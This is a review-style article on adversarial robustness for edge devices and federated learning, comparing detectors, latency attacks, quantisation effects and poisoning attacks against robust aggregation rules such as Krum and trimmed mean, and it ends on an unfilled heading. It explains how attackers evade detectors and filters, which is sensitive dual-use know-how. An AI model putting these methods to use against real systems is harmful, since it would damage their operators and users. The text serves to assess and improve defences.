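*RobustEdge* (Moitra, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector for devices that collect data and send them to the cloud. The detector is a three-layer network whose weights take up about 12 KB. Each layer's score is the average magnitude of its outputs. Training pushes this score towards 0.1 for clean images. For adversarial images, it pushes the score towards 0.9 in the first layer, 1.3 in the second and 2 in the third. The layers train one after another, each with the earlier ones frozen. The adversarial images come from PGD attacks on a separate classifier.

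Most images don't need all three layers. For each layer, Moitra and colleagues set boundaries from the scores of 1,000 clean images:

- In the first two layers, the device passes an image that scores below the 62nd percentile and blocks one that scores above the 97th. Anything in between goes on to the next layer.
- In the last layer, it blocks everything above the 92nd percentile and passes the rest.

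The detector is designed so that about 65% of clean images exit after the first layer. If the same share of the remaining images exited after the second, the average check would take 0.49 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, compared with 1.3 milliseconds for all three layers. The table gives the times measured on the Raspberry Pi for CIFAR-100 images. The energy figures are these times multiplied by the current and voltage that the paper lists.

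| Step | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, exit after layer 1 | 0.3 ms | 0.43 mJ |
| Detection, exit after layer 2 | 0.6 ms | 0.86 mJ |
| Detection, all three layers | 1.3 ms | 1.87 mJ |
| Sending the image by wi-fi | 3.5 ms | 6.72 mJ |

Early exit cut the detection energy by 66%, to about 0.64 mJ per image. Even if the detector catches every attack, it saves energy on this device only when more than 9.5% of inputs are attacks, or 28% without early exit. Moitra and colleagues tested it with 50% attacks. At that rate, blocking the 10,000 adversarial images in a set of 20,000 saves about 67 joules of transmission energy, while the checks use 13. If only 1% of the images were attacks, the checks would still use 13 joules but save 1.3.

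The paper also claims that detection on the device makes the whole system over 166 times more energy-efficient than detection in the cloud. Its energy breakdown doesn't support this figure for total energy. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, blocking every attack only halves the transmission energy. Detection used 25 to 64 times less energy than two earlier methods, so the total cannot fall by more than a factor of 64. The 166-fold figure presumably leaves out the energy for sending clean images.

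Detection quality varied with the attack. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. "Error" is the percentage of adversarial images that fool the classifier and, where there is a detector, also get past it. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-100: AUC | CIFAR-100: error without / with detector | TinyImageNet: AUC | TinyImageNet: error without / with detector |
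|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, bound 8/255 | 0.978 | 96 / 0 | 0.977 | 95 / 0 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.80 | 89 / 6 | 0.70 | 94 / 10 |
| AutoAttack, bound 16/255 | 0.80 | 69 / 13 | 0.71 | 77 / 18 |
| Random noise | 0.973 | 77 / 0 | 0.975 | 71 / 0 |

The detector does best on attacks that resemble its training examples. It is much weaker against AutoAttack, even though the permitted change there is twice as large. It also flags random noise as reliably as it flags PGD attacks, so it may be responding to any graininess. If so, it might also flag a grainy photograph taken in dim light. On clean test images, false alarms lowered the system's accuracy from 62% to 59% on CIFAR-100 and from 53% to 50% on TinyImageNet, so it lost about one in twenty of the images it would otherwise have classified correctly.

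### EdgeShield and adversarial patches

An adversarial patch, such as a sticker on a stop sign, covers a small part of the picture but can change the pixels there by any amount, not just up to 8/255. *EdgeShield* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained patches covering 6% of the image against five networks. The patch for VGG16 cut that network's accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, from 70.33% to 0.83%.

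Adversarial patches work by causing unusually strong activations, which EdgeShield detects in the first two layers of an ordinary VGG16. At each position in the image, it averages the activations over all channels (the features the layer computes), and the highest average is the image's score. It flags images that score above the value that 95% of clean images stay below. The method needs no training and no examples of patches.

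The F-score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, was between 97.4% and 97.6% for the five patches. In a test where half the images are attacked, a detector that catches every patch and wrongly flags 5% of clean images scores 97.6%. EdgeShield therefore caught nearly all the patches, and most of its remaining errors were false alarms. False alarms matter more in ordinary use, where attacks are rarer. If one image in 1,000 carries a patch, 100,000 images contain 100 attacks and cause about 5,000 false alarms, so 98% of the alarms are false.

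On an Apple M2, a laptop chip, a check took 25.8 ms, compared with 98.8 ms for the full VGG16. The paper's headline 30-fold speed-up comes from using only the first layer of MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, and that detector scored only 83.2% on the hardest patch. The full MobileNetV2 took longer than the far larger VGG16 on the same chip, which suggests that the software ran it inefficiently and inflated the speed-up. The other two processors tested were for desktop computers, so how long a phone or sensor would take is unknown.

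### Attackers who know about the detector

The results for both detectors assume that the attacker ignores the detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, showed how much this assumption matters. They tested ten detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge:

- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector and attacks only the classifier.
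- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the developers trained it, but doesn't have the detector itself.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters and looks for inputs that fool it and the classifier together.

One of the ten was a separate network trained to distinguish clean images from adversarial ones, which is also the idea behind RobustEdge. Against zero-knowledge attackers, it was 98% accurate on handwritten digits. Perfect-knowledge attackers got past it every time, and had to change the digits only about 10% more than without a detector, and CIFAR-10 images less than 5% more. All ten detectors failed against attackers who targeted them. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

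Moitra and colleagues call some of their tests white-box because the attacker has the classifier used to make the detector's training examples, but none of their attacks targeted the detector. Zhong and colleagues also trained their patches only against classifiers. In Carlini and Wagner's terms, both papers report zero-knowledge results.

This is a serious gap for a detector that runs on a device, because anyone who owns the device may be able to extract the detector and become a perfect-knowledge attacker. An attacker hardly needs to extract EdgeShield, because its layers come from a standard network that anyone can download and its only other parameter is a threshold.

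Newer detectors use a range of signals. *FeatureLens* (2025) applies small standard classifiers to image features, which makes it light enough for embedded devices. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers, and *AdvScan* (2026) analyses the device's power consumption while the model runs. Attackers cannot compute the gradient of power consumption directly, although they might approximate it with a model of their own.

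*PatchBlock* (2026) searches the image for statistically unusual regions and suppresses them. It recovers up to 77% of a model's accuracy under strong attacks such as the Google Adversarial Patch. That attack dates from 2017, so the result doesn't measure how well PatchBlock works against a patch designed to evade it.

Developers can also clean up every image before classifying it. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (2026) tested this on MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, two networks common on small devices, and concluded that systems relying on such cleanup are effectively unprotected. Cleaning up an adversarial image did not restore the right answer, but it changed the model's output in a consistent way. The paper therefore proposes comparing the outputs before and after cleanup and treating a large difference as a sign of attack.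 This builds on feature squeezing, an earlier method that was barely better than chance against a PGD attack (AUC 0.505) in the comparison by Moitra and colleagues. The newer version needs testing against attackers who know about it before anyone relies on it.

A local detector can still be useful against careless attackers and old attacks. To defend against more careful attackers or newer attacks, the device could send the server a random sample of the inputs it accepts, to be checked by a second detector whose parameters the attacker doesn't have. This would mean transmitting more data and giving up some of the privacy that local detection was meant to protect.

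### What quantisation does to robustness

Models on small devices usually run in a reduced form, which affects their robustness. Quantisation stores each weight or activation in fewer bits, typically 8 instead of 32. This cuts memory to a quarter, but the device must round each number to the nearest of only 256 possible values.

Rounding can remove an adversarial change or enlarge it. Suppose a layer can store only multiples of 0.1. If an attack moves an activation from 0.50 to 0.53, both values round to 0.5 and the change disappears. If it moves an activation from 0.54 to 0.57, the stored value goes from 0.5 to 0.6, so the next layer receives a change of 0.1 instead of 0.03.

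The evidence on whether quantisation makes models more robust is mixed. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 8-bit models on edge hardware resisted some attacks better than the full-precision originals, but notes that the study only applied existing attacks and did not look for weaknesses specific to the hardware. *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025) summarises other work in which robustness did not rise or fall steadily with the number of bits, and quantisation made almost no difference at a certain attack strength. It also cites a finding that plain quantisation makes models more vulnerable, because errors grow from layer to layer. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) makes the same argument about language models on small devices and warns that the added errors could weaken safety training.

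The type of attack explains part of the disagreement. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) tested a ResNet34 at several levels of quantisation. Low precision weakened attacks that spread small changes over all the pixels, but gave no significant protection against patches. A patch causes changes far larger than the rounding step, so rounding cannot remove them. Patches made for one precision also worked well at others, so an attacker doesn't need to know how the developers compressed the model.

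Some of the apparent protection is probably gradient masking. Small changes to a rounded value often have no effect, so the gradient gives the attacker little guidance. The paper attributes the weaker pixel attacks to distorted gradients and proposes adversarial training on the quantised model with randomly varying precision as a remedy.

Quantisation can also weaken the detector. RobustEdge worked well at 16 and 12 bits, but at 8 bits and below it missed more attacks. It also used more energy, because fewer images exited early. Developers therefore need to test the exact version they ship.

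### Attacks that overload the device

A latency attack aims to slow a model down. The usual target is object detection, in which a model draws boxes around objects such as cars and people in a picture. The network first proposes thousands of candidate boxes and discards those with low confidence. A step called non-maximum suppression then compares the remaining boxes and removes duplicates. Its running time grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes. Going from 28 boxes to 24,000 raises the number of pairs to compare from 378 to about 288 million.

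In *Overload*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) made adversarial images that raise an object detector's confidence in as many boxes as possible. On an Nvidia Jetson NX, a small computer for cameras and robots, the attack raised the median processing time of YOLOv5s, a compact detector, from 16.4 to 217.8 ms. In a simulated pipeline of 1,000 images, the frame rate fell from 43.5 to 4.3 per second when every image was adversarial, and to 12.3 when only a quarter were. A car at 50 km/h travels about 30 cm in the 23 ms the pipeline took per image on average without the attack, and over 3 m in the 230 ms it took when every image was adversarial.

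The same attack slowed an A100, a data-centre processor, from 16 to 54 ms. Moving the model from the cloud to the device thus makes it more vulnerable. However, the attack needs white-box access, and nobody in this study tested it with a physical object in front of a camera.

The simplest defences are a time limit and a cap on the number of boxes. Both keep the device responsive, but the results may still be wrong. If the model skips an image when time runs out, it misses every object in that image. A cap would rarely affect normal images, which had at most a few hundred candidates in the Jetson results, but under attack the false boxes can displace real ones. *Can't Slow me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds that a good cap is hard to choose for uses such as crowd counting, where an image may contain very many real objects.

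#### Adversarial training that takes the hardware into account

Wang and colleagues developed a form of adversarial training, called Underload, that teaches the model not to produce the false boxes. It starts from the number of boxes a given device can process in time. If $C$ is the number of candidates, $S$ the speed at which the device compares boxes and $B$ the bandwidth between its processors, the device keeps up as long as

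$$\alpha\,\frac{C^2}{S}+\beta\,\frac{C}{B}<T-T_{\text{net}}$$

where $T$ is the time allowed per frame, $T_{\text{net}}$ the time the network itself takes, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that the developers measure. At 30 frames per second, $T$ is 33.3 ms. For the smallest YOLOv5 model on the Jetson NX, Chen and colleagues measured a total of 22.6 ms for an image with 11,925 candidates and 39.8 ms for one with 16,405, so the limit for that device lies somewhere between.

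During training, Underload makes adversarial examples that raise the model's "objectness", its confidence that a region contains any object. It changes mainly the background, because creating a false object takes a smaller change in empty road or sky than in an area that already contains a real object. Leaving the real objects mostly untouched also protects clean accuracy. Training stops when $C$ reaches its limit, so a weaker device gets a more heavily trained model.

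The table gives the mean average precision of YOLOv5s, in per cent, on everyday photographs and driving scenes. A box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the true one. Phantom Sponge and Daedalus are earlier latency attacks.

| Attack | Everyday photos: undefended | Everyday photos: Underload | Driving: undefended | Driving: Underload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 68.9 | 50.7 | 34.6 |
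| Daedalus | 12.8 | 50.3 | 6.4 | 28.8 |
| Phantom Sponge | 7.5 | 61.3 | 7.6 | 25.1 |
| Overload | 4.5 | 53.3 | 4.7 | 26.5 |

On a Jetson Orin NX, a newer model, the defence raised the frame rate under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second. It lowers clean precision by 4.4 points on everyday photographs, which is the figure Wang and colleagues emphasise, and by 16 points, nearly a third of the original score, on driving scenes, where speed matters most. They also took their timings on the everyday photographs. Underload trains with a bound of only 1/255, so it may not hold against larger changes.

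### What the local copy gives away

The strongest attacks on detectors and the latency attacks both need the model's weights. When a model runs in a data centre, attackers have to send it queries, which the operator can limit and record. Someone who owns a phone or camera can attack the model on it in private, as many times as they like. In federated learning, a malicious client doesn't have to extract the weights, because the server sends the current ones to every participant. If many devices run the same model, exposing it on one puts the others at risk (*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, 2026).

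In *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2022) measured the risk from a participant that behaves normally throughout training, then uses its own model to make adversarial examples and sends them to other participants. For example, a spammer who helps train a shared spam filter could test messages against the local copy until one gets through. The server has nothing to detect, because the participant never sends it a harmful update.

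The experiment compared three ways of training with 40 clients whose data differed. Under FedAvg, all clients end up with the same model. Under local training, each client trains alone. Under FedEM, a personalised method, clients train together but each gets a model suited to its own data. None of the three used adversarial training in this experiment. The outside attacker trained a separate substitute model. CelebA contains photographs of faces, and Fake News contains articles that the model classifies as true or false. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

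| Data | Training | Clean | Attack by another client | Attack by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FedAvg | 93 | 0 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Local | 38 | 33 | 38 |
| CIFAR-10 | FedEM | 76 | 13 | 21 |
| CelebA | FedAvg | 78 | 0 | 13 |
| CelebA | Local | 61 | 37 | 34 |
| CelebA | FedEM | 81 | 13 | 26 |
| Fake News | FedAvg | 61 | 0 | 25 |
| Fake News | Local | 79 | 23 | 48 |
| Fake News | FedEM | 76 | 26 | 48 |

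With FedAvg, attacks by another client always succeeded. Local training resisted best on the two image sets, but on CIFAR-10 its models were so inaccurate that attacks had few correct predictions to change. FedEM's resistance there was between that of FedAvg and local training, because each client's model differed somewhat from the attacker's.

#### Why similar data make attacks transfer

*Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* offers a theory of when an attack on one client's model also works on another's. If changing the weights by a distance of 1 changes the loss by at most $\iota$, then for an adversarial example $x'$ with correct label $y$,

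$$\big|L(w_A,x',y)-L(w_V,x',y)\big|\le\iota\,\|w_A-w_V\|$$

where $w_A$ are the attacker's weights and $w_V$ the victim's. Suppose $\iota$ is 2, the weights are 0.5 apart, and the example causes a loss of 5 on the attacker's model. Its loss on the victim's model is then at least 4, so it probably fools that model too.

The second part of the argument bounds the distance between the weights. Both clients start each round from the same shared model, and they move apart further if their shares of each class differ. If one client has 90% cats and 10% dogs and the other has half of each, the differences add up to 0.8. (The theorem as printed subtracts one client's total from the other's, which always gives zero, but the experiments use the difference for each class.)

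An upper bound of this kind guarantees that attacks transfer between very similar clients, but not that they fail between different ones. In the experiments, the gap between the two losses grew with the difference in data, but the rank correlation was only moderate (a little over 0.4 on one dataset and 0.5 on the other).

Differences between clients' data do little to protect a model in practice, since undefended models fail almost completely under these attacks whether the data are IID or non-IID. The differences interfered with adversarial training much more than with the attacks. A VGG11 network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 reached 81.57% accuracy under one of the attacks when the clients' data were IID, but only 47.52% when they were non-IID.

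The paper's own defence adds a learned filter that splits each image into components and weakens those that attacks exploit. In the non-IID setting, it raised accuracy under attack from 47.52% to 52.58%, but lowered clean accuracy from 86.14% to 83.56%. On photographs of house numbers, it raised accuracy under the same attack by only 1.3 points, from 27.64% to 28.95%.

These attacks also need few resources, since a single participant can make adversarial examples that transfer. By contrast, according to the paper, studies of poisoning often assume an attacker who controls 10 to 25% of all clients, which could mean millions of phones for a popular keyboard app.

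### Giving clients different models, or hiding the weights

Personalised models make the attacker's copy less useful, but the FedEM results show that personalisation isn't enough without adversarial training, so Kim and colleagues combined the two in pFedDef. They report that it raised accuracy under attacks from other clients by at least 60% in relative terms (for example, from 20% to 32%) compared with ordinary FAT. FedEM also requires a lot of computation, although pFedDef lets weaker clients do less of the adversarial training. Lorica's separate adapters for each client are a lighter way to personalise a model, but every client still holds the same frozen base.

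Personalisation partly works against federated learning, because clients benefit from each other's data by making their models more alike. It also protects clients least when their data are similar. An attacker who can choose a victim could pick one whose data resemble their own, or join the federation with data like the victim's.

Another response is to keep the weights in protected hardware, a part of the processor that runs the model without letting the device's owner read them. The attacker would then be roughly like the outsider in Kim and colleagues' experiment, who had to craft attacks on a substitute model. With FedAvg, accuracy under attack was 0% on all three datasets when the attacker had the weights. Against the outsider, it rose to 2% on CIFAR-10, 13% on CelebA and 25% on Fake News. The outsider's substitute was trained by the same method with a different random seed, so an attacker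 with less suitable data might do worse. But a device's owner can feed inputs to the model, record its answers and train a better substitute on them.

Keeping the model secret would help most against latency attacks and attacks on detectors, because the published ones rely on gradients from the model itself. In federated learning, however, the hardware would have to protect training as well as inference, because the client needs the weights to compute its update. The protected area would also have to hold the activations, gradients and optimiser state, on devices that often lack the memory even for adversarial training.

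## Poisoned updates and how a server filters them

Under FedAvg, the server averages whatever numbers the clients send. Suppose five clients with equal amounts of data each send a change to a single weight. The four honest clients send 0.10, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.45, which average 0.25. To lower the weight by 2, the malicious fifth client sends −11, which makes the average of all five −2. With 1,000 clients, it would only need to send a larger negative number. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, therefore treat plain averaging as a rule that a single compromised device can control.

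The simplest countermeasure is a norm limit, also called norm clipping. The server shrinks any update longer than a chosen limit $M$ before it averages:

$$g_i\;\to\;\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\ \|g_i\|/M)}$$

With $M=0.5$, the −11 becomes −0.5 and the average of the five updates is 0.10. The malicious client still slows training, but it can no longer choose the weight's final value.

### Rules that replace the average

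Robust aggregation rules change how the server combines the updates. In the formulas below, $n$ is the number of clients in the round, $g_i$ the update from client $i$, $g_i[j]$ its value for weight $j$, and $f$ the number of malicious clients the server prepares for.

The coordinate-wise median treats each weight separately and takes the middle value:

$$\mathrm{median}\big(g_1[j],\dots,g_n[j]\big)$$

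The trimmed mean also works weight by weight. The server sorts the values, removes the $\beta$ largest and the $\beta$ smallest, and averages the rest. With $g_{(i)}[j]$ for the $i$-th smallest value,

$$\frac{1}{n-2\beta}\sum_{i=\beta+1}^{n-\beta}g_{(i)}[j]$$

Krum looks at whole updates. It gives each one a score, the sum of the squared distances to its nearest neighbours, and uses the update with the lowest score as the result:

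$$s(i)=\sum_{k\in N_i}\|g_i-g_k\|^2$$

Here $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $g_i$. In the example with five clients and $f=1$, each score covers two neighbours.

| Update | Two nearest updates | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 and 0.25 | 0.0325 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 and 0.10 | 0.0125 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 and 0.10 | 0.0250 |
| 0.45 | 0.25 and 0.20 | 0.1025 |
| −11 | 0.10 and 0.20 | 248.65 |

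Krum selects 0.20. The trimmed mean with $\beta=1$ drops −11 and 0.45 and averages the other three, which gives 0.18. Both results are slightly below the honest average of 0.25.

Krum has a weakness in large models, because a distance adds up differences over all the weights. If two honest updates differ by 0.01 in each of a million weights, the distance between them is 10. A malicious client could change one weight by 10 and look no more unusual than that. Bulyan addresses this by combining the two approaches. The server applies Krum repeatedly to select $\theta\le n-2f$ updates, then averages, for each weight, the $\gamma\le\theta-2f$ selected values closest to their median:

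$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_{i\in C_j}g_i[j]$$

where $C_j$ is the set of selected clients whose values for weight $j$ are closest to the median.

Each rule works only up to a certain number of malicious clients. The table uses the conditions that Zhang and colleagues list in their benchmark.

| Rule | Condition | Most malicious clients among 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | $2f+1<n$ | 24 |
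| Trimmed mean | $2f+1<n$ | 24 |
| Krum | $2f+2<n$ | 24 |
| Bulyan | $4f+3\le n$ | 12 |

Fang and colleagues allow 25 for the trimmed mean, which leaves a single value, the median. Bulyan is the strictest. With 51 clients and $f=12$, it selects 27 updates and averages only three values for each weight, so it discards most of what the honest clients learned. Krum keeps only one client's update. A common variant, Multi-Krum, averages several of the lowest-scoring updates to discard less. Krum and its relatives also compare every pair of updates, which takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 clients and almost 500,000 for 1,000.

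The server has to guess $f$. Guessing too low lets malicious updates through, and guessing too high discards honest ones. All four rules also require access to each client's individual update, which secure aggregation prevents.

### Why harmful updates get through

An attacker who knows about the filter will send a value closer to the honest updates than −11. If the fifth client sends 0.12, its Krum score is 0.0068, lower than the 0.0089 for the honest update of 0.20, so Krum selects the malicious update. The weight then moves by less than half the honest average. One such round does little harm, but the attacker can push in the same direction every round.

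A malicious client can do more damage when the data are non-IID. Suppose the honest clients have very different data and send −0.50, 0.10, 0.40 and 1.00. Their average is still 0.25. If the fifth client sends −11, the trimmed mean removes it along with the honest update of 1.00. The remaining three values average exactly zero, so the model stops learning even though the malicious update was removed. With the narrower spread, the same attack only lowered the result to 0.18. Because of client drift, honest updates are probably more spread out in FAT than in the ordinary training on which researchers usually test these rules.

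Fang and colleagues explain why the rules' mathematical guarantees offer less protection than they seem to. The guarantees for the median and the trimmed mean describe how fast the error shrinks as the amount of data grows, but they ignore constant factors, so an error 100 times larger would satisfy the same guarantee.

Fang and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. They told the server exactly how many clients were malicious, which gave it an advantage. The attackers saw only the data and models on their own devices, and coordinated their updates to push the shared model away from the direction in which it was learning. The table shows the percentage of test images that the resulting neural networks misclassified. The tissue images come from patients with colorectal cancer.

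| Rule | Digits: no attack | Digits: random updates | Digits: crafted updates | Tissue: no attack | Tissue: random updates | Tissue: crafted updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11 | 10 | 75 | 29 | 30 | 73 |
| Trimmed mean | 6 | 7 | 14 | 17 | 25 | 69 |
| Median | 6 | 6 | 28 | 17 | 20 | 57 |

Krum did worst on both datasets, perhaps because an attacker who gets one update selected controls the whole round. Attackers who could also see the honest clients' data and models did more damage, raising the trimmed mean's error on digits from 14% to 23%. Fang and colleagues tried to repair the rules by having the server test the clients' models on validation data and remove those that increased the loss. This worked against the attack on the trimmed mean but not the one on Krum.

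### What the 2025 benchmark found

Papers that propose a defence usually test it against a few attacks chosen by its designers. Zhang and colleagues instead ran 15 attacks against 17 defences, using two datasets, two training algorithms, and both IID and non-IID data, for a total of 2,040 combinations. The table gives average clean accuracy, in per cent, under the model-poisoning attacks. The IID and non-IID columns cover only the training algorithm in which clients send an update after every gradient step.

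| Defence | MNIST, overall | CIFAR-10, overall | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4 | 57.2 | 71.2 | 47.0 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 | 70.4 | 45.5 |
| Bulyan | 56.4 | 63.0 | 69.8 | 44.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 61.8 | 72.6 | 39.8 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 91.9 | 52.3 |
| Norm limit | 77.9 | 65.4 | 82.6 | 61.8 |
| DnC | 83.3 | 69.8 | 95.1 | 66.1 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 95.4 | 88.3 |

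DnC looks for the direction in which the updates differ most and removes the updates furthest along it. FLTrust compares updates with one the server computes from its own trusted data.

On MNIST, Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean did slightly worse on average than no defence. The simple norm limit beat all three on both datasets. Non-IID data lowered the accuracy of every defence in the table, and the median lost almost 40 points. Only FLTrust stayed close to its IID result. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for non-IID data.

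The ranking changes for backdoors and other attacks through the training data. On MNIST, these attacks succeeded 76.7% of the time with plain averaging. Krum reduced this to 29.1% and Bulyan to 27.8%, while the norm limit left it at 75.6%. Choosing a defence by clean accuracy alone could therefore leave a server with almost no protection against backdoors.

Hiding within the spread of honest updates can also limit the damage an attacker does. The ALIE ("a little is enough") attack keeps its changes small relative to the variation among honest updates. On CIFAR-10, it lowered average accuracy only from 71.2% to 70.1%, although it did much more damage on MNIST. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the attack's settings, which are estimated by a fixed formula that doesn't suit every dataset. Plain random noise lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 50.3%, a larger drop than most of the sophisticated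 attacks caused. Fang and colleagues found random updates almost harmless on digits, but they drew their random values from the range of the clients' real updates. The benchmark's noise can be far larger, and several of its defences don't limit the size of updates.

### Attackers who do not coordinate

Most strong attacks assume that malicious clients share information and agree on what to send. If 20% of the clients in a federation of one million phones were malicious, an attacker would have to coordinate 200,000 devices in time with the training rounds, and network operators might notice the traffic.

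*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) removed this requirement. Each compromised device works alone, though the same malware may have infected all of them. It has its own data and the shared models it receives, but doesn't know which defence the server uses. It uses past changes in the shared model to estimate how large a harmful change the server is likely to accept. The attack aims to make the model useless in general, not just on particular inputs.

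Mouri and colleagues tested the attack on shopping records, which the model sorts into 100 classes. In one setting, all 100 clients took part in every round. In the other, the server picked 1% of 10,000 clients each round. In both, 20% of the clients were malicious. The table gives the drop in clean accuracy, in percentage points, for the stronger of XFED's two versions. Without an attack, accuracy was between 72% and 75% for all the rules listed.

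| Defence | Loss with 100 clients | Loss with 10,000 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 67.5 | 70.7 |
| Median | 36.3 | 44.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 43.4 | 61.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 17.5 | 40.2 |
| FLAME | 52.9 | 71.0 |
| FLTrust | 8.8 | 2.9 |

FLAME groups updates by direction, clips those it keeps and adds noise. It did no better than plain averaging in the larger federation. Mouri and colleagues suggest that defences of this kind do badly because they look for outliers, and XFED's updates are designed not to be outliers. The median and the trimmed mean discard extreme values for each weight separately, which removes part of the attack.

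In most of the XFED tests, all clients had a similar mix of data, so the filters failed even in the case that is easier for them to handle. XFED also did more damage than attacks that use more information, usually by a wide margin, although the attack by Fang and colleagues was sometimes more damaging against the rules it was built to defeat.

Other attackers may still find coordination worthwhile. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes an attack in which a separate server collects the malicious clients' updates and adjusts them before they go to the real server. The attacker must know the defence in use. Against MUD-HoG, a defence that tracks each client's history, the attack reduced accuracy on handwritten digits from 92.62% to 9.22%, slightly worse than guessing. Shaaban and colleagues also propose a recovery method, in which the server uses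 stored updates to estimate what the clients would have sent without the attack, then rebuilds the model from those estimates. They report that this restored accuracy to about 90% with at most one-twentieth of the resources needed for retraining. The same group designed the attack and the recovery method, so the method still needs to be tested against an attacker who knows how it works.

### When a round draws too many malicious clients

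A limit such as 24 of 51 applies to the clients in a single round, and the server picks those clients at random from a much larger population. Even if few clients are malicious overall, an unlucky draw can put them in the majority.

If a share $p$ of a large population is malicious and the server picks $K$ clients, the chance of a malicious majority is

$$P=\sum_{i>K/2}\binom{K}{i}p^i(1-p)^{K-i}$$

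With five clients per round, three malicious ones are a majority. At $p=0.35$, the terms for three, four and five malicious clients are 18.1%, 4.9% and 0.5%, so they have a majority in about 23.5% of rounds. At $p=0.05$, this happens in only about 0.12% of rounds. But training takes many rounds. Over 2,500 of them, the number Zhang and colleagues did not need to consider because all their clients took part every time, the chance of at least one malicious majority is

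$$1-(1-0.00116)^{2500}\approx 94\%$$

Larger rounds make such draws much rarer, as long as the malicious share is well below half.

| Clients per round | 5% malicious | 20% malicious | 35% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| 11 | 0.0006% | 1.2% | 14.9% |
| 51 | practically 0 | 0.00008% | 1.4% |

With 11 clients per round and 5% malicious, the chance of at least one malicious majority in 2,500 rounds falls from 94% to about 1.4%. With 51 clients and 20% malicious, it is about 0.2%. At 35% malicious, the expected number of rounds with a malicious majority is about 34 in 2,500, even with 51 clients per round. The FE-MNIST experiment by Zizzo and colleagues used only three clients per round. At that size, with 5% malicious, malicious clients would have a majority in about 18 of 2,500 rounds.

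An attacker can also defeat some rules without a majority. With five clients in a round, Krum can tolerate only one malicious client, and if 5% of all clients are malicious, two or more turn up in 2.3% of rounds. With 51 clients in a round and a 20% malicious share, the number of malicious clients would exceed Bulyan's limit of 12 in about 21% of rounds.

This may partly explain why Multi-Krum did so much worse against XFED in the larger federation. When 100 of 10,000 clients take part in each round and 20% of all clients are malicious, a round includes 20 malicious clients on average. A server that prepares for exactly 20 will face more than that in about 44% of rounds.

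A model can recover from one bad round. Later honest rounds can repair some of the damage, and a server that tests each new version can return to the previous one if accuracy collapses. A backdoor planted in that round would be harder to notice. Including more clients in each round reduces the risk, but it also brings in more slow devices.

### How many clients are malicious in practice

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022) that production systems have a far smaller share of malicious clients than attack papers assume, and that simple limits on the norm of each update are enough to protect them. The arithmetic supports this argument if the share is small.

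Suppose 1,000 of one million phones, or 0.1%, are malicious. With 50 clients per round and 2,500 rounds, the server receives 125,000 updates, of which about 125 are malicious. If a norm limit caps each update at length $M$, a malicious one can move the average by at most $M/50$. All 125 together can move the model by at most $2.5M$ during training, while honest clients keep pulling it back. At a 20% share, the same calculation gives 25,000 malicious updates and a total of $500M$. At 0.1%, even with only five clients per round, the chance that malicious clients form a majority in any of the 2,500 rounds is about 1 in 40,000.

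Mouri and colleagues reject the conclusion that real systems are safe with FedAvg. They accept that directing a huge number of devices is impractical, but argue that the XFED attack doesn't require it. Malware has spread widely before, and it could poison updates on each phone without further instructions. In the 10,000-client setting, making 5% of clients malicious lowered accuracy by about 22 points under SignGuard, a defence that groups updates by the signs of their values.

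XFED removes the need for coordination, but this answers only part of the argument, because the attacker still has to infect the phones, and 5% of a million is 50,000. The smallest share of malicious clients in the XFED experiments was 1%, ten times the share in the calculation above. Mouri and colleagues also tested FedAvg without a norm limit. The defence in their comparison closest to a norm limit clips updates and then averages the larger of two clusters. It lost 71 points in the 10,000-client setting, but again with 20% malicious clients. Nobody in this exchange has shown that a well-chosen norm limit fails when one client in a thousand is malicious.

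An attacker can run many simulated phones on a few computers, so fake clients could raise the share of malicious clients more easily than malware. Two earlier attacks, MPAF and PoisonedFL, rely on this. Mouri and colleagues point out that client verification may detect fake clients. The realistic share therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to register a fake device, which an operator can influence more easily than the number of infected phones.

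Any share of malicious clients is also large in a small consortium, where one dishonest hospital among ten makes up 10% of the clients. Mouri and colleagues consider coordinated attacks unrealistic there, because the attacker would have to break into several well-protected organisations. This reasoning doesn't cover a member that joins with bad intentions. Norm limits restrict how far a client can push the model but not in which direction, which may explain why they did so little against backdoors in the benchmark.

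### Trusted data on the server

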